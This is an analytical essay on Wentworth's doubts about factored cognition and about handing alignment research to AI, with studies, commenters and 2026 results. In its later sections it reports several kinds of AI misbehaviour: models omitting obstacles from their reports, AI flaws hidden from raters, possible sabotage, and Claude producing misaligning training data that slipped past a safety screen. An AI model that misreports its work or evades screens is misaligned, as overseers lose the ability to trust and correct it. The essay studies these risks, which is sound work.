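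Wei Dai also asked how Wentworth could separate the two causes by looking at human institutions, where everyone has some reason to claim credit. Wentworth pointed to the startups he had worked for, which had about 20 people. Most of them weren't trying to game the system, but the startups still had many coordination problems. This is decent evidence that shared goals don't remove the difficulty. It is weaker evidence about what free labour could do, since startups don't have any.

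Shah put more weight on the members being identical, which should leave less room for office politics. Because every position in the tree runs the same model, developers could also work out a sophisticated protocol once and use it everywhere, whereas a human organisation has to teach its procedures to each new employee. The bureaucracy could be far larger too. If each agent can ask two subquestions, 100 rounds of training approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ agents, or about 10³⁰. Shah expected the approximation to be fairly poor, but thought that a tree growing this fast could use strategies no human bureaucracy can.

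Wentworth accepted the point about protocols. If so much depends on them, he said, researchers should make them central to their proposals and test them on people now. The other points did not persuade him. He argued that an AI that imitates people will share the habits that make people hard to organise, and that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He also objected that someone could defend any idea by supposing that everything changes at some enormous size.

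Shah replied that he had in mind an AI that competently pursues its task, without a person's other wants. He admitted that getting such an AI may be the hard part. He could easily picture a coalition of Shahs outperforming one Shah, provided they had time to develop their protocol. Wentworth also thought a small team of Wentworths would do far better than he does. Neither had evidence to settle what happens in a tree larger than any human organisation.

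### The lawyer and the business owner

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) proposed the work that led to sandwiching experiments. In these experiments, a person tries to get good work out of a model in a subject where the model is skilled and the person is not. Experts only score the result at the end. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for example, the person wants software but can't fully specify or check it, so a model drafts the requirements. The researchers measure how closely non-expert supervision matches expert supervision.

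Wentworth loved the idea because it tests whether people can separate knowing a subject from knowing what they want, but he disagreed that the outcome was uncertain. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows the law. People have had centuries and plenty of money to make this partnership work, yet Wentworth still expected a much better contract from an owner who was also a legal expert. He had seen the same problem with product designers who couldn't code and with people choosing a mortgage.

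One commenter replied that sandwiching is a way to score any technique for supervising AI and needn't involve dividing the problem. Another suggested that the lawyer and the owner struggle because two human brains can exchange only limited information, so their case may be a poor guide to people working with machines. In chess, teams of humans and computers beat either alone for a while, but eventually the humans only hindered the computers.

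The first results were better than Wentworth's examples might suggest. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered difficult questions better than the model or unaided people did. *Confirmation bias* (2025) tested whether more elaborate help would improve on consulting a model. The elaborate help gave no overall advantage across two studies, even though the second recruited more committed participants and let them check facts online. The model was already very accurate, which may have left little room for improvement.

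These results fit part of the prediction. Consulting a model helps, as consulting a lawyer does, and researchers have struggled to improve much on that. But questions with known answers don't test communicating what you want, which Wentworth thinks is the hardest part of the partnership.

### Safe parts, unsafe wholes

Supporters of factorization also hope it will make AI safer, since people can inspect small pieces. Wentworth argues against this in a short post from August 2022. He understands how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, and how to write software that trains a neural network on it, but he still doesn't know what is going on inside the trained network. Transistors are also simple tools that don't pursue goals, yet people can build AI agents that do out of them, if such agents are possible at all.

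Wentworth allows a partial exception for corrigibility. If every member of an organisation accepts correction, and each is capable enough to predict what the whole will do, they can make the organisation accept correction too. People who each see only one small piece can't do that. He could watch a single logic gate and make sure it did nothing suspicious, but watching every gate this way would do almost nothing to stop a malicious program.

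A commenter replied that supporters think engineers can choose to combine understandable parts into an understandable whole, as engineers routinely do with huge systems, and that the remaining work is mostly organising a large enough project. No supporter, the commenter said, thinks understandable parts guarantee an understandable whole. The commenter was more worried that equally powerful opaque systems might be much easier to build. Another reader doubted that anyone understands even today's big systems well enough to guarantee their safety.

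A third reader suggested that optimists about HCH must think language is a good interface. This surprised Wentworth, who had never considered that anyone might believe it. He said people rarely disagree about what the word "tree" means, but customers constantly fail to explain to sellers what they want.

### Dividing work among AI agents

AI agents now provide a more direct test than office life. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave language models the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves, and their system completed it without an error. The system made a separate call to a small model for each move and repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded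 answers that were too long or badly formatted.

The arithmetic shows why voting matters so much. Suppose each call is right with probability *p*, and every wrong call gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. An answer that wins by *k* votes is then right with probability

*pᵏ* / (*pᵏ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*).

If one call in a thousand is wrong, a million moves without voting will almost certainly include a mistake. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes cuts the chance of an error on any one move to about one in a billion, so the whole sequence succeeds about 99.9 percent of the time. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they weren't entirely, since one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

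Meyerson and colleagues decided what counted as a step and told the models which strategy to follow. They say they tested the ability to carry out a plan, and they leave open whether some important problems can't be divided or can be divided only in ways that are too hard to find. So the result shows how far models can get when people have already divided the work, which Wentworth never disputed. In a preliminary experiment, they also let models choose how to break up long multiplications. They call the results promising, though people have known for centuries how to divide that task.

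Meyerson and colleagues also argue that tiny tasks should be safer, because people can restrict and audit what each agent does. The logic gates example is a problem for this argument. An auditor who sees a single legal move of one disk learns nothing about the purpose of the full sequence.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues let the models do more of the dividing. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and computing budget. In some teams, a lead agent split up the task and checked the others' work. These teams scored 81 percent higher than a single agent on financial analysis, partly because they could research several things at once. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. On repairing real software, teams scored 2 to 15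 percent lower, though those tests used only 20 problems per configuration.

The records of the Minecraft tasks show teams splitting work badly in the way Wentworth describes. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and everyone could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's job was necessary. The team and the single agent had equal budgets, so every message between agents also used up resources that a single agent could have spent on thinking. HCH assumes that helpers can be added without drawing on a fixed budget, so these losses don't rule out gains from a much larger budget.

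*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied teams of agents building web applications and let total spending rise as the teams grew. The amount of text each agent had to process was lowest in teams of about eight and started rising again at sizes far below Shah's 2¹⁰⁰. The study measured efficiency, so larger teams may still have been worth the money for some jobs.

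## Can alignment research be handed over to AI?

Many researchers hope that AI will take over alignment research. If an AI could do all of it, nobody would need to divide the work among people. Wentworth's main worry about this plan is the people who would assign the AI the work.

*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* opens with a comedy sketch called "The Expert". A client asks for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them, but the client concludes that drawing them is possible in principle.

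A well-meaning expert might ignore the nonsense in the client's request and supply what the client needs. But the expert may also deliver something that looks right and hide its flaws, or guess wrongly what the client wants. Sometimes each side wrongly believes it understood the other.

Most proposals for outsourcing try to make the AI a better expert, for example by training a language model on human ratings of its alignment research or letting several copies of it work together. Neither helps a client who doesn't know what to ask for or which requests make sense. Wentworth expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle whenever people try to outsource thinking they couldn't do themselves.

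He also finds the sketch too optimistic, because it already includes a competent expert. A client who knows nothing about a subject may well hire someone equally ignorant. Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who says American cars are ugly because the people running the companies have bad taste and can't recognise a good designer. With a language model, the equivalent of hiring is choosing which behaviour to prompt for or reward, and a rater who can't tell expert thinking from a confident imitation will reward both.

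The client may not realise that the work has failed, and then trial and error can't help. In Wentworth's example, a manager asks GPT-3 whether people will be happy with a plan and trusts its answer. Wentworth expected at least 30 percent of people hoping to outsource alignment research to recognise that mistake, but he expected real mistakes to be subtler.

Better design can prevent some errors. In a story Wentworth retells, an aeroplane had identical, adjacent levers for the flaps and landing gear, and pilots kept retracting the wheels as they came in to land. Attaching a rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever solved the problem. An AI interface could likewise be made to look less like a chat with a person, perhaps by printing "The mysterious pile of tensors says:" before each reply. But the designer has to know which mistakes to prevent, and for alignment research that takes expertise in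 alignment. An interface also can't do much to help people understand ideas that depend on several others they haven't learned.

Wentworth advises anyone who hopes to outsource alignment to study it first, especially how to align AI much smarter than people, because studying tricks that fail once an AI becomes clever won't teach them what to ask. He doubts that anyone will become a real expert soon, but knowing a little more usually leads to slightly better results.

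One commenter objected that if people can't recognise a good solution from an AI, they can't recognise one from a colleague either, so human research would fail too. Wentworth answered a similar point by saying that people who work on the problem get better at checking solutions to it. On that reading, he is mainly arguing that people need to prepare first, and much of the work could be handed over to AI later.

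### Tools that leave the thinking to people

Earlier the same month, Wentworth had written about more modest AI tools for alignment researchers. He compared them to Google Search, which is useful but didn't make anyone a hundred times more productive. He thought such tools might double the speed of the slowest steps in work on the hard problems, or at best make them five to ten times faster. Coding an experiment took him hours or days, while working out which experiment would be useful took weeks or months. If a project needs 38 days of deciding and two days of coding, a tool that makes the coding instant saves only 5 percent of the time.

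Wentworth expected most tool builders to miss the slow steps because they had never done the research. He compared them to a startup that makes products for laboratory biologists. If none of the founders had much laboratory experience, he guessed, their chance of building something really useful would fall about tenfold, even if they carefully studied how biologists work.

A commenter put the loss at 30 to 80 percent. Google Scholar, spreadsheets and coding assistants help researchers in fields their makers may know little about. The commenter called this evidence meagre, and doubted that any of these products had even tripled the speed of research. Both estimates of the loss are guesses, but a factor of ten would be a good reason for builders to learn the subject first, while 30 percent would put off few of them. One builder who replied to Wentworth had already spent six months learning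 it and didn't think that was enough.

### Predicting what researchers would write

Another plan is to have a model imitate alignment researchers. It should do at least as well as they would have, and it could work faster. Wentworth called this easily the best of the "Dumb Alignment Ideas", but his August 2022 post on imitation explains why he thought it could give only limited help.

Ideally, developers would copy researchers into a simulation where they could work undisturbed for decades. In practice, people who talk about handing over alignment research usually mean using a language model that predicts text. They might prompt it for a johnswentworth post from 2050. If the model can't extrapolate far beyond its training data, the post will contain nothing new. If it can, it may predict that a hostile AI will have taken over by 2050 and produce what that AI would write while pretending to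 be Wentworth. Asking for a post from 2025 was safer because the model didn't have to extrapolate as far.

Wentworth measures the difficulty in bits. Suppose the model gives humanity a probability *p* of surviving advanced AI. Picking out the futures in which it survives then takes

log₂(1/*p*) bits.

One chance in 32 is five bits, and one in a million is about 20. When the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is that small, most futures without one are strange. For example, an asteroid may have ended both AI research and the blog posts about it. Asking for a future without a takeover therefore doesn't produce one where researchers finish their work, unless that outcome was already fairly likely.

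A commenter suggested asking the model for a post by someone who has spent 30 years in a stable, research-friendly environment. Wentworth replied that all the training text comes from our world, so the model would write what a present-day author imagines such a person writing. Another commenter proposed a loop in which the simulated researcher repeatedly wakes on the same day, with notes on all the previous work. Both this loop and running thousands of copies of today's researchers mostly avoid simulating a dangerous future. Wentworth's argument is much weaker against these versions, though they still depend on how far the model can continue a line of research that nobody has finished.

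He also said that in an emergency, if models were going to reach human level the next month and nobody could delay their release, people should prompt them for alignment research from the future. They should start only slightly ahead of the present and read each result before going further.

Developers now also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which makes the models less like pure predictors of human text. The danger that a model will impersonate a future AI is less relevant to models trained this way, but someone has to judge whether they have done the tasks well.

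### Is checking easier than doing?

People routinely pay others for thinking they couldn't do themselves, and one commenter said this describes most white-collar jobs. This arrangement works because clients can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce. If the same is true of alignment research, the client doesn't need to be an expert.

Wentworth thought most of these cases had other explanations. The buyer might have been able to do the work, have only wanted to impress other non-experts, or have been buying something standard, such as a simple will. Patients are poor judges of treatments, but other doctors can judge them to some extent. The commenter brought up the heads of Apple, Tesla and Boeing, none of whom could design their products alone. Wentworth answered that Steve Jobs could basically have done any single piece of the iPhone, that Elon Musk knows how to do nearly everything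 Tesla does well, and that Boeing's planes are probably far worse than they could be. This line of reply is hard to test, and it comes close to explaining away every counterexample.

Another commenter asked what the buyer can observe. President Kennedy didn't have to understand rockets to see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon and returned. A conventional trial can show people who could never have invented a vaccine that it works. Louis XV could offer plenty of money for a smallpox vaccine, but nobody in his day had a standard way to tell whether a medicine worked. The commenter agreed with Wentworth that alignment still has no standard way to tell whether a solution works.

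A reviewer of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* argued that if understanding an idea were no easier than inventing it, someone who solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong answer. The reviewer didn't think we live in that world, and thought a very cautious developer might get some use out of outsourcing, while a reckless one might ask its AI about alignment and carry out the reckless plan it suggested. Elsewhere, another commenter worried that people are too easy to convince, because informal arguments can look good despite hidden flaws.

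Training can make those flaws more common, as Wentworth argues about RLHF. *A minimal viable product for alignment*, by the safety researcher Jan Leike, proposed aiming first for an AI that can do alignment research. A commenter on it raised the same problem and concluded that checking wouldn't be easier than doing. Someone answering a similar argument thought the claim that checking gives no advantage until the checker is almost perfect was obviously wrong. Both points can be true, because a better reviewer catches more bad proposals, but the ones that get through will be those the reviewer is worst at judging. A reviewer who can't follow a proposal can reject it or ask for an explanation, so the dangerous mistakes are those in proposals the reviewer feels sure about.

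*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (June 2024) traces most of Wentworth's disagreements with Christiano to Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth looked at things in his house, such as the refrigerator, the carpet and the flip-flops, and guessed that most had faults he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. If buyers don't notice a fault, the manufacturer has little reason to fix it. He expected alignment work by AI to be bad for the same reason. He gave almost no probability to Christiano being right about checking, but still thought there was a significant chance that people could outsource most alignment work successfully.

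One reader doubted that this belief was the main difference between the two men. Another said that he mostly learns good things about popular products, and that a purchase can improve his life even if a better version is possible. This argument works well for consumer products but less well for alignment, where a single hidden fault could be fatal.

### Which research can people check?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in detail for automating alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His goal is an AI that safely does this research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence, so if people could build a safe superintelligence without AI help, they could build this AI first and finish the remaining work much faster. A plan that relies only on humans also assumes that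 they can recognise a solution.

Carlsmith admits that judging an AI's work may be harder than judging a colleague's. People often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do good research, but they may lack such evidence about an AI that has learned to please its raters. Human experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

Carlsmith thinks the difficulty depends on the kind of research. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, in which people run experiments, argue about what the results mean and test their interpretations with further experiments. He thinks humanity has a good record of judging such work, especially when mathematics can help. Conceptual research, such as identifying threats that nobody can test for yet or deciding on an overall strategy, is harder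 to judge. People can only think and argue about it, and philosophy and politics suggest that they often go on disagreeing.

Carlsmith would therefore automate the experimental work first. AI researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on debate, interpretability and ways to catch a deceptive model, and people could use the improved methods to judge conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that developing expert-level AI researchers won't require major conceptual advances. The other risks he lists include sabotage by the AI, too few examples of good alignment research to train on, and companies not allowing enough time.

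The plan answers a good part of Wentworth's argument, because a client who can run the experiment doesn't have to take the expert's word. But researchers would test their checking methods mostly on questions with known answers, then rely on them for questions whose answers nobody knows. At that step, Wentworth's client again has trouble judging the expert's work. In January 2025 Wentworth argued that research that looks right but is wrong is a bigger danger than a scheming AI.

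A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* worried that, in the race between capabilities and alignment research, capabilities work may be easier to automate, however hard people try to automate alignment. Developers can ultimately judge capabilities work by revenue or by the output of chips and electricity, and they can try again after a failure. Alignment work depends on human judgement, which may be faulty, and a failure may be permanent.

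### The charge of avoiding the hard part

In the post on tools, Wentworth wrote that people usually turn to tool-building to avoid working on the hard problems. A commenter on the later post made the same charge against outsourcing, and a supporter of automation denied it. The supporter wanted people to do alignment research now, partly because it would prepare them to automate it. The supporter also argued that if today's researchers would succeed with a lot more time, they would have a reasonable chance with many AIs of roughly human ability. The supporter added that non-experts work productively with experts all the time, and that the video is a parody.

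In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth extended the accusation to most of the field. He compared researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his example, Alice spends months on eliciting latent knowledge, realises she is getting nowhere and leaves for other work, while Bob spends the same months on debate, gets some small results and keeps his funding. When this happens across a field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter. Wentworth thought many researchers also flinched from the hard questions within seconds and found justifications afterwards, such as the hope that near-term AIs would solve them.

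Wentworth partly blamed recruitment through university clubs run by the effective altruism movement, and wanted people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc. He apologised for being unfair to the people he described, and told them to take their objections to earlier posts, including this sequence.

A critical reviewer replied that much of this supposed streetlighting is people sensibly choosing problems they can make progress on. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of scholars at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and disliked his guesses about the mental failings of people who disagreed with him. A more favourable reviewer found the account of flinching insightful, but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity.

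The story of Alice and Bob is plausible wherever funders reward visible results. Wentworth himself says it's compatible with Bob having chosen the right problem. Even if some people like automation because it spares them harder work, their motive isn't evidence about whether it will succeed.

### AI research in 2026

By late 2026, AI had produced major results in mathematics, where checking is unusually reliable. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove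 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. On 21 November, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People can therefore check some work that they could neither produce nor read in full. The client here was also an expert, as Wentworth recommends, though we can't tell from one case how much that mattered. There was also no risk of an incoherent request, like the one for seven perpendicular lines, because mathematicians had long agreed on exactly what they wanted proved.

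Anthropic has also tried AI on alignment research. In a stress test reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. They let Claude practise against the screen, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. The result supports Carlsmith's optimism about experimental work, because the researchers could measure whether the data passed the screen and what it did to the model. It also supports the worry about fooling reviewers, because Claude learned through practice to produce harmful data that passed the screen.

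OpenAI described a failure that is harder to notice in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI could measure the omissions in tests, but a client who doesn't know that a file is missing has no reason to ask about it.

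One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* wondered whether an AI could supply proofs with its alignment research. Another comment imagines an AI giving a shopper a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is the best choice by the shopper's own long-term values, but the shopper can't tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about those values. Similarly, a customer can in principle use verification tools on a contractor's code, but saying precisely what the code should do may take as much work as writing the code.

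Lean could check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians have stated the hypothesis precisely. There is no agreed, equally precise statement of what makes an AI aligned. If an AI offered a proof that its successor was safe, a computer could check every step, but people would still have to decide whether the proof used the right definition of "safe". Deciding that is conceptual research, which Carlsmith considers the hardest kind to judge.
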